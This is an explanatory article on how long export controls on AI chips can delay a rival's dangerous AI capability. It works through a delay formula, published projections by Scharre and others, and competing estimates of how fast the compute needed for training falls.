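# Compute denial as delay: how long chip controls can postpone a dangerous AI capability

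## Postponing a capability instead of preventing it

Compute denial means withholding computing power from a state, company or group to keep it from building advanced artificial intelligence. A government can block sales of the specialised chips used to train AI systems, block sales of the machines that make those chips, or stop data centres from renting the chips out. The United States began applying such measures to China on a large scale in October 2022. But the computation needed to build a system of any given ability falls every year as researchers find better methods, so a chip shortage that rules out a dangerous system today will not rule it out forever. The value of compute denial therefore depends on how long it postpones that system.

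### Training compute and the control of chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, computers adjust these numbers by repeated calculation over data until the model performs well. Researchers count the arithmetic operations in FLOP (floating-point operations) and call the total the model's training compute. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at around 10^25 FLOP. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, also from CSIS, estimates that GPT-4's training used about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip, and that a single model could need millions by 2030. FLOP measure the amount of work, not its speed, so in principle a developer with a tenth of the chips can do the same work in ten times the time.

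Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Chip limits therefore hinder training a model much more than running it.

Governments can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, which are information and can be copied easily by anyone who has them. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) contrasts this with chips, which are physical objects whose holders can keep others from using them. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed and memory. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster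 of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, though an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial plant.

The small number of suppliers also helps, because a few allied governments can restrict most of the supply if they agree to. In 2020 the Taiwanese firm TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung held the rest. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Sastry and colleagues report that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. For chipmaking equipment as a whole, the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes 89% of the value added in 2024 to the United States, Europe and Japan.

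American rules now cover chips, chipmaking tools and remote access to chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security barred exports of the most capable chips to China in 2022 and tightened the limits in 2023. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Controls on chipmaking tools also date from 2022, and the Bureau revised them in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A November 2026 rule extends the controls to remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting them.

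### Two goals for denial

A government has a fixed-capability goal when it wants to keep an actor from reaching a stated level of AI capability at all. Barnett has such a goal in mind when he discusses "catastrophically dangerous" models, meaning models that could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build others that could, or be modified to do either. Such a model is dangerous whether or not someone else has a better one, so Barnett proposes restrictions that apply to everyone, with an international ban on training runs above a set amount of compute and large clusters gathered into monitored data centres.

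A frontier-relative goal is to keep an actor behind the best existing systems, whatever level those have reached. Most official reasoning about American chip controls has had this kind of goal. In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the earlier "sliding scale" policy, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, was out of date (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The new goal, to keep "as large of a lead as possible", was still relative to the frontier. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) find that the second Trump administration is returning to the older idea, with a reported plan to sell chips about 18 months behind the best. They also describe a proposal by Representative John Moolenaar to permit exports only while American AI computing power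 is at least ten times China's.

Either goal can be met without the other. If a rival stays exactly a year behind the leader for a decade, the frontier-relative goal of a one-year lead is met throughout, but by the end the rival has every capability the leader had at year nine. Preserving a lead is therefore no evidence that a dangerous capability is out of the rival's reach. Conversely, if all developers stopped short of a dangerous level, the fixed-capability goal would be met even if the rival had caught up.

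### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* to explain why postponing a capability is a different goal from preventing it. A developer spends *i* dollars on training. The state of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, H(*i*), and the state of algorithms determines the performance those operations produce, A(H(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, so the same spending yields better performance next year than this year.

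The improvement has an access effect, meaning that a given level of performance costs less to reach and more actors can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvement also has a performance effect, because each actor can train a better model than before on the same budget.

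Pilz and colleagues give an example in which three types of actor with constant budgets try to train a model with a "Capability X". At first, none of them can afford it. After one round of improvement in compute efficiency, a large investor can train the model, but a smaller company and an individual cannot. The company reaches X after the second round and the individual after the third. By then, the large investor has advanced beyond X. Heim and Pilz give a version of this example in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, in which the large investor already has a more dangerous Capability Y when the company reaches X.

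Because of the access effect, controls can't deny a capability permanently. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a capability halves every year and that controls hold an actor's supply constant. If that supply is one-eighth of today's requirement, the actor can train the model in three years. If it is one-thousandth, the wait is about ten years. Cutting the supply by a further factor of more than a hundred therefore adds about seven years, and under these assumptions an actor with any compute at all can eventually train the model.

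Controls could prevent a capability instead of postponing it if the compute requirement stopped falling while still beyond the actor's reach, if the actor's own supply shrank as fast as the requirement, or if the actor failed to learn the better methods. Each of these conditions is hard to meet. Pilz and colleagues assume at first that everyone shares in the improvements, then relax the assumption. OpenAI, for example, published the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy slows the access effect for outsiders, but they still learn through leaks, employees who change jobs and their own research. Barnett concludes that governments must limit AI research as well as compute if they want to restrain progress for more than a few months. He judges continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and expects that if it goes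 on, control through compute will become infeasible at some point, for example once a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The performance effect explains why a frontier-relative goal can remain achievable as algorithms improve. Better algorithms also help the leader, who applies them to a larger budget. Leaders have also raised their budgets faster than others; training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security writes in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* that advancing the frontier takes ever more computing power, while reaching any given level takes less and less. He expects China to remain a fast follower for as long as the American advantage in compute lasts.

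This advantage has limits. Where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago in handwritten digit recognition, leaders stop gaining and followers catch up. A better model also may not protect against a worse one. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. For harms like that, the lead is worth little, so it matters a great deal when the weaker model arrives.

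### Delay and lag

The *lag* is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it, whatever the cause. The *delay* is how much later the follower reaches it than it would have without controls.

Suppose the leader reaches some capability in January 2027 and a follower under controls reaches it twelve months later, in January 2028. Without controls, the follower would have reached it in September 2027, eight months behind the leader. The controls have therefore delayed the follower by four months. The other eight months of the lag have other causes, such as less money, fewer experienced researchers or a decision to let the leader find out what works.

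The difference between the follower's lag with and without controls equals the delay only if the controls don't change when the leader reaches the capability. If lost chip sales or revenue had also slowed the leader by four months, the lag would have been eight months with or without controls, but the follower would still have arrived four months later. The delay can even be negative if controls provoke an effort that brings the follower to the capability sooner.

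Comparing the dates on which two developers release models of similar ability gives at least a rough measure of the lag between them. Estimating a delay requires a model or an argument about what the follower would have done with more chips, because nobody can observe that. Heim and Pilz call the lag between a large investor's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others the "critical period", and suggest that governments may sometimes want to delay that spread, or "buy time", by limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute.

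### What the length of the delay depends on

How long controls delay a capability depends on the actor. A rival state may have a large budget, chips bought before the controls, its own chip factories and an intelligence service able to steal a finished model. A firm has fewer of these resources and often rents its computing power, so a rule on remote access may affect it more than a rule on shipments. A small group could not pay for a leading training run even without export controls, so they barely change when it gets the capability. That depends on how quickly training becomes cheap and whether somebody publishes a model the group can use. An estimate of the delay for China therefore does not apply to a terrorist group. Controls on a rival also do not stop the leading country's own companies from building a dangerous model, and a fixed-capability goal like Barnett's would require preventing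 that too.

For any of these actors, the length of the delay depends on four quantities. One is the size of the shortage, which can be expressed as a compute penalty, the factor by which controls reduce the compute an actor gets for a given amount of money. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a penalty of five means that the same money buys H(*i*)/5 operations instead of H(*i*). The penalty differs from the ratio between two countries' stocks of compute. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American advantage over China at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, but treating that whole ratio as the penalty would overstate the delay, because American companies have also spent more and some of the gap would exist without controls.

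How fast the training requirement falls matters just as much, because it determines how soon a given shortage stops being an obstacle. This rate is very uncertain. The estimates Barnett cites range from a threefold to a sixtyfold fall per year.

Export controls restrict new purchases but leave an actor with the chips it already has, and a chip remains useful for several years after its sale. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the Chinese company DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that entered China before the rules were tightened in 2023. If an actor already has enough chips to develop a dangerous capability, stopping further sales may not delay the first model with that capability at all, though it would still limit how many experiments the developer can run and how many users it can serve.

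Finally, an actor may not need to train a model from scratch. It can train one on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation, or adapt a model that someone else has trained. Adaptation typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Barnett puts the largest at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once an open-weight model has the dangerous capability, a shortage of training compute no longer delays anyone who can obtain the file and the few chips needed to run it.

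## Projections: turning a compute shortage into years

Suppose that training a model with some capability takes *R* operations today, and that better methods divide this requirement by *a* every year. An actor can put *C* operations into a training run, and its supply grows by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years the requirement is R/a^t and the supply is C × g^t. The actor can train the model once its supply equals the requirement, which happens at

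t = ln(R/C) / (ln a + ln g)

Now suppose that controls cut the supply once, by a factor *p*, and leave its later growth alone. The actor starts from C/p instead of C, and its extra wait is

delay = ln p / (ln a + ln g)

The distance to the capability, R/C, has dropped out. A single cut therefore postpones a capability that is almost within reach by as long as one that is many years off. For a tenfold cut, the formula gives these delays:

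| Yearly fall in the requirement (*a*) | Supply constant (*g* = 1) | Supply doubles every year (*g* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Tenfold | 1.0 year | 0.77 years |
| Sixtyfold | 0.56 years | 0.48 years |

A hundredfold cut doubles every figure, because ln 100 is twice ln 10. For an actor with constant supply, a tenfold cut causes a delay of two years if *a* is three, the low end of the published range, but less than seven months if *a* is sixty, the high end.

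The formula holds only for an actor that would have fallen short of the requirement, or just met it, without the controls. If an actor has five times the compute it needs, a tenfold cut leaves it with half the requirement. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will drop to what the actor has left in about seven and a half months, rather than the two years the formula gives. An actor with more than ten times what it needs loses no time.

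### Controls that slow growth

Controls may also slow the growth of an actor's compute instead of cutting it. A ban on newer chips largely has this effect. The delay is then the time the actor needs to reach the required compute at the slower growth rate, minus the time it would have needed at the old rate.

Suppose a capability needs a thousand times more compute than an actor has, and the requirement falls threefold a year. If the actor's supply triples every year, it reaches the capability in about 3.1 years. If controls cut that growth to 1.5-fold a year, it takes about 4.6 years, a delay of about a year and a half. If the requirement instead falls tenfold a year, the waits are about 2.0 and 2.6 years, and the delay is only about six months.

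With growth controls, the delay does depend on the distance to the capability, because these controls take away little compute at first. After one year, the actor in this example has half the compute it would otherwise have had, and after three years it has an eighth. With *a* at three, the delay is about six months for a tenfold gap and almost three years for a millionfold gap. A government that expects a dangerous capability soon gets little from slowing growth, and would have to cut the existing supply to postpone the capability by much.

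### Scharre's projection of 2024

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, made the fullest early projection of what chip controls would do to an actor's training costs. His study for the Center for a New American Security starts from GPT-4, whose final training run in 2022 he puts at $50 million. He then extends trends measured by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI development:

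- The compute used for the largest models doubles every 7.0 months.
- The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years.
- Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months.

Compute is growing faster than computing power per dollar, and the difference implies that spending on the largest models doubles every 9.7 months. Scharre presents the results as extensions of current trends, not predictions.

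For an actor that can buy the latest chips, a model equal to GPT-4 would cost $4 million to train in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. A leading model of 2028 would cost about $10 billion to train, but an equivalent would cost $160 million in 2031 and $10 million in 2033. Scharre summarises this as a thousandfold fall within five years, though his doubling times give a factor of about 740. He expects that as the price drops, someone who can afford to train such a model will also be willing to publish it. Open equivalents appeared 35 months after the protein-structure model AlphaFold, 14 months after GPT-3 and seven months after GPT-3.5.

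Scharre assumes that the controls work perfectly and that the banned performance level stays fixed, as American officials had said it would. A restricted actor can then get no chip better than Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. It can still match a leading model by buying more of the old chips or running them for longer, but it pays more per operation than others do, and the gap grows as their chips improve. It pays about twice as much in 2022, nearly four times as much in 2024 and ten times as much by 2027. A leading model that cost $280 million in 2024 would have cost the restricted actor about $1 billion. In 2028, it would pay $120 billion for a model that costs others about $10 billion.

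Scharre concludes that restricted actors would soon be unable to afford the frontier, but would reach any given level of capability only two to three years after the leaders. This figure follows from the delay formula. A tenfold penalty equals 3.3 doublings, and algorithmic progress makes up one doubling every 8.4 months, so an actor that spends what the leader spent in 2027 reaches the same capability about 2.3 years later. Each further year without better chips adds four months to the delay. Given the confidence interval on algorithmic progress alone, the 2.3-year estimate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.6 years.

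Two of Scharre's cost figures for restricted actors look too low. He writes that algorithmic progress would cut the cost of matching a leading 2026 model from over $10 billion to around $50 million by 2030, and the cost of matching a 2028 model from $120 billion to $600 million by 2032. Both are falls of about two-hundredfold in four years, but an 8.4-month doubling time for algorithmic efficiency gives only a 52-fold fall. A two-hundredfold fall matches the combined effect of better algorithms and better hardware, and these actors are assumed to get no better hardware. With algorithmic progress alone, the costs would be about $200 million and $2.3 billion, and a restricted actor would reach Scharre's prices about 16 months later than he projects. The estimate of two to three years does not depend on this error.

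Scharre regards his penalty as an upper bound because smuggling, rented computing power and better Chinese chips would all reduce it. However, he leaves out the engineering difficulty of running very many older chips together, which would increase it. The penalty might also stop growing. In one scenario he considers, chips approach physical limits and stop improving at a level equivalent to a halt in 2031. The penalty would then settle at about 38, and the restricted actor would lag about 3.7 years behind an unrestricted actor spending the same amount.

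### The projection with current inputs

The whole calculation depends on a fixed performance threshold, and American policy has since moved away from it. Under the reported plan to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best, the penalty would be much smaller. At recent rates of improvement, chips that old provide about 1.6 times less computing power per dollar. That would delay a buyer by only about five months if it could get as many chips as it wanted.

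The growth rates have changed less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1.36-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar, slightly below Scharre's 1.39. Its figure for algorithmic progress, 2.8-fold a year, comes from the same research as Scharre's 2.7. But investment by leading developers has grown about threefold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold in Scharre's projection. The table below keeps Scharre's assumption that chips stay frozen at the 2020 level. It applies both sets of inputs, along with faster algorithmic progress, to a capability that a leader reaches in 2027. In the third column, the restricted actor's budget stays at what the leader spent in 2027. In the last column, it keeps growing at the leader's rate.

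| Inputs | Penalty in 2027 | Lag, constant budget | Lag, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre, 2024 | 10 | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| Fogelson and colleagues, 2026 | 8.6 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| The same, requirement falling tenfold a year | 8.6 | 0.94 years | 0.63 years |
| The same, requirement falling sixtyfold a year | 8.6 | 0.53 years | 0.42 years |

These lags are also delays if the restricted actor would otherwise have matched the leader's spending and skill. With the 2026 inputs, the lower end of Scharre's estimate still holds if the actor's budget stays constant, but not if that budget grows like the leader's or the training requirement falls much faster than 2.8-fold a year.

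### Whether small developers converge on large ones

A separate argument holds that large amounts of compute will eventually stop mattering much. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer, which multiplies its investment by about 3.6 every year, with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both benefit from better hardware, at 1.4-fold a year, and better algorithms, at 2.8-fold. The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which falls as training compute rises:

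L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

*C* is effective compute, which is actual operations multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much compute is used. Each tenfold increase in *C* removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

The two developers start at the same level. The leader's advantage grows for about 3.3 years, then shrinks because the leader is already near the floor while the small developer is still approaching it. By the tenth year the gap is less than half its peak. Gundlach and colleagues infer that restricting compute may not be enough to keep leading capabilities from becoming ubiquitous, and suggest that governments may also have to regulate data, algorithms and research.

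This convergence does not shorten the delay for a fixed capability. If a capability appears at a certain loss, it requires a certain amount of effective compute, and the small developer reaches the capability when its own effective compute grows to that amount. The exponent of 0.155 determines how much performance the leader gains in the meantime, but does not affect when the small developer gets there. The lag between the two developers actually grows. With the inputs of Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three people who made the original argument, the small developer follows the leader's path at about 55% of its speed. It reaches the leader's year-five level after about nine years and the leader's year-ten level after about eighteen, so the lag doubles from about four years to eight, even though the difference in performance eventually becomes negligible on a measure with a ceiling.

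Diminishing returns can lengthen the wait for a more demanding capability. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times more training compute. A developer with a constant budget, whose effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year, would need about 3.4 years to achieve that increase.

Convergence matters more for the frontier-relative goal, because it reduces the value of a lead. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between two developers disappears on any measure that rises smoothly with compute and has an upper limit, provided both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On measures without a limit, the gap normally persists unless performance rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Chess has both types of measure. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human, so extra computing power adds almost nothing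 to a program's win rate against people, but its strength relative to other programs may keep rising.

Dangerous capabilities can likewise have a ceiling in some respects but not others. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm, and Fogelson and colleagues accept that compute controls only delay such a capability. But the number of targets an attacker can strike at once has no obvious ceiling, so an advantage in compute can last there.

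There is little evidence for convergence so far. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models available at a fixed low price had quickly drawn closer to the best models overall. But when they used model size as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing. They are also unsure whether their equation applies to models that learn by trial and error or from data generated by other models. The equation describes how models learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, and newer training methods can teach skills that the text does not contain.

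### Whether new methods reach the restricted actor

All these projections assume that the restricted actor benefits from new methods as fast as everyone else. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) partly test this assumption in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They used the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate progress shared by all developers from advantages specific to one company. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times more effective over the period. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. Shared and company-specific methods contributed about equally to that fall.

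An actor that received only the shared half would face a slower fall in the requirement than the whole field does. Halving the logarithm of *a* turns a tenfold yearly fall into a 3.2-fold one, and with constant supply it doubles the delay from any cut. But a restricted actor may have good methods of its own. Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used compute over 40 times more effectively than models at the 10th percentile from the same company. Some of that spread probably comes from specialised training, so it doesn't translate directly into a general advantage, but it is larger than the tenfold penalty Scharre projected.

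The restricted actor would fare much worse if it had to discover everything itself, since researchers need compute to test new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this by assuming that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. They forecast the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, which slow after about 2028, they expect the slowdown to delay systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and those with 80% reliability by seven years.

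Whitfill and colleagues modelled a slowdown at a leading developer, whereas the target of export controls can still learn from others. Their assumption therefore gives an extreme case for the thousandfold gap above. If the actor has to find all its own methods, controls that cut the growth of its compute supply from threefold to 1.5-fold a year also slow its algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year. It then needs 8.5 years to reach the capability, and the delay is 5.4 years instead of a year and a half.

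### Whether compute is what holds the actor back

The formula also treats compute as the only obstacle. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the leading models to their training compute, so this is a reasonable assumption for an actor trying to match the frontier. It is weaker for older capabilities, where efficiency counts for more. Scharre lists training data, engineering and skilled staff among the things that may limit large training runs. If an actor needs two years to gather the data and people for a model, and can overcome a chip shortage in the first eighteen months, the shortage may add no delay.

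An actor can also change how it uses its compute. Suppose it normally puts a tenth of its chips into its largest training run and the rest into experiments and serving users. After a tenfold cut, it could still do the same run by using every remaining chip. That would halt its experiments and its service to users and set back later models, but the first dangerous model might arrive on time.

A restricted actor can also spend more instead of waiting for better algorithms to reduce the cost. In Scharre's projection, it could match a $1.5 billion leading model in 2026 for a little over $10 billion, if it could find enough old chips and make them work together. Most companies could not afford that, but a determined state could. Scharre notes that the Apollo programme cost the equivalent of $25 billion a year at its peak and that the largest governments could spend hundreds of billions.

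## Measurements of how fast the compute requirement falls

How long a cut in compute delays a capability depends heavily on how fast the compute needed to train it falls. Researchers have tried to estimate this rate by comparing released AI models. For each model, they need its training compute, a measure of its ability and its release date. Developers often keep the compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a year or two, so there is little data and the estimates differ widely.

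### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

People use "algorithmic progress" for two rates. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's ability. Frontier progress is the amount that better methods add to the best models. Measuring frontier progress directly would require training a model as good as today's best with older methods, such as those of 2020, and nobody will pay for that. Researchers instead train small models with old methods and extrapolate.

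When one country restricts another, catch-up progress determines the delay, because the leader reaches the capability first and the restricted country follows. Catch-up progress is probably faster than frontier progress because a follower can train on text written by the leader's model, hears which methods work, and knows from the start that the goal is achievable. Under an international ban like the one Barnett proposes, nobody would have reached the capability, so these advantages would not exist and frontier progress would be the better guide to how long the ban could delay it.

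### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

The most direct way to measure catch-up progress is to fix a level of ability, such as a score of 30 on some index, and list every model that reached it in order of release. The researcher keeps only the models that took less compute to train than all the earlier ones on the list, then fits a straight line to their compute, on a logarithmic scale, against release date. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the requirement. The researcher repeats this for other levels and combines the results.

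*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and ability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The compute requirement fell 16-fold a year at the median ability level. An average across levels, using weights Scher chose by judgement, gave a 57-fold fall a year, which Scher rounds to 60.

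Much of the difference between these two figures comes from one level, an index score of 45, where the fitted line falls about 30,000-fold a year. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, but methods had obviously not improved that much in a week. Even without Grok 3, the line at this level falls more than 3,000-fold a year. Leaving out this level lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

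As a check, Scher compared two models that Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B. The two were about equally capable before any reasoning training, and the newer model was clearly better after it. A tenfold fall in that time corresponds to about 40-fold a year. Based on this and earlier research, Scher expects a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

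*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used the same method as a secondary check. Across ten levels of ability, it found that the compute requirement fell between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues consider the method unreliable because so few models determine each line. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the requirement would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year.

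### Fitting a statistical model

Researchers can also assume an equation that links compute, ability and date, and fit it to all their models at once. This makes each estimate less dependent on a few models, but the equation may be wrong.

The best-known estimate is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall per year that people often round to three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for this halving time as 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a fall of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold per year. For image classification, Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar halving time of nine months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its figure of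 a two- to sixfold fall per year.

The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and leaves out later stages such as training in step-by-step reasoning. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, discusses this problem in a review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho's review also gives a much wider interval for the study, 1.5-fold to 64-fold, calculated from updated data.

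For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

C = k ln F + b

Here *k* measures how much ability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, because Meta trained all the models in a family in the same way. The average *k* was 0.168. Fixing *k* at this value gives *b* for every other model, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. A year of better methods therefore raised ability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

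The sixfold figure depends heavily on *k*, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, with a 95% interval of 1 to 10, and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 50. A simple regression on compute and date also gives 20-fold. When Ho and colleagues instead estimated *k* from all models with known compute, they got 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold. That approach overstates the effect of compute, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Whitfill and colleagues obtained about 3.5-fold from Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using time horizons as the measure of ability.

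None of these estimates fully captures improvements in later training, because few developers publish how much compute they spend on it. The effect could be large, because early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, takes this into account, and his best guess is that the compute requirement falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from one day to the next.

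### Evidence from prices

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the cost of using a model of a given ability falls. They multiplied prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the amount of text each model processed and produced on a test. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

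Some of this fall in price came from competition and cheaper hardware. Counting only open-weight models removes the effect of competition, because any company can host them and they therefore sell at close to cost. Dividing by the fall in hardware prices removes the effect of cheaper hardware. After both adjustments, the price still fell about threefold a year.

The result concerns the cost of running models, not training them, so it does not confirm the 2024 estimate. Developers can lower running costs by training a smaller model for longer, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting running compute tenfold this way takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. They can also use distillation, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) proposes as the main reason for the fall in running costs. Prices can therefore fall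 quickly even if the compute needed for training does not.

### Objections to the high estimates

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, thinks MIRI's method overstates catch-up progress. One reason is that developers increasingly tune their models to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. This makes newer models look more capable than they are, so the compute requirement seems to fall faster than it does.

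Scher accepts this as a limitation. Ho and colleagues looked for such tuning by comparing scores on tests whose results companies had publicised with scores on other tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the publicised tests, a difference that was not statistically significant. With their value of *k*, that corresponds to about a doubling of compute, which is small compared with a fall of 16-fold or more every year. But the comparison would miss any tuning that raised scores on both groups.

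Another objection is that the results are unstable. Most of MIRI's lines use eight models or fewer, and errors in the compute estimates can make the lines too steep, because the method always selects the models that seem to have used the least compute. Depending on which models Scher included, the results for single levels ranged from almost no fall to a fall of more than 19,000-fold a year, and sometimes far more. Scher replies that most of the results are still well above threefold a year, and that the main estimate by Ho and colleagues uses only twelve models.

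Shah also suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were inflating the results, because both had used a lot of compute for their level of ability. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim. Still, an inefficient model is easier to catch up with than an efficient one, so a follower trying to match a dangerous capability first reached by an efficient developer may need more time than the average suggests.

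Reasoning models perform better partly because they generate long chains of reasoning before answering, which takes more compute per use. Some of the compute requirement has therefore moved from training to use. Scher thinks this shift matters little for catastrophic misuse and points to a study in which AI systems produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success. Shah replies that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks current models can do. The extra compute per use probably affects how widely a state short of chips can use a dangerous capability more than whether it can use it at all.

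Distillation also makes newer models appear to need less compute, since the estimates leave out the compute used to train the larger model that produced the training data. This is the right way to count catch-up progress if the follower can obtain the larger model's outputs, because the follower then doesn't have to train that model. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, but including them changed their estimate only from sixfold to fivefold.

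Shah nevertheless agrees that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. He and Scher each forecast how much compute a model would need, by September 2026, to match one that DeepSeek released a year earlier. Scher's forecast amounts to a 20-fold fall and Shah's to a 13-fold fall, though Shah thinks even this measure will overstate real catch-up progress.

### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

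*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. The researchers trained small language models with and without certain changes, such as a different optimiser, and measured the compute needed to reach the same performance. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. Even when the researchers included published estimates for innovations they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

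They attribute most of the gap to innovations whose benefit grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example in which a new method doubles efficiency in a training run of 10^15 FLOP but improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. The most important real case is the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which began replacing the older LSTM in 2017. In the experiments, the Transformer was about eight times more efficient than the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one.

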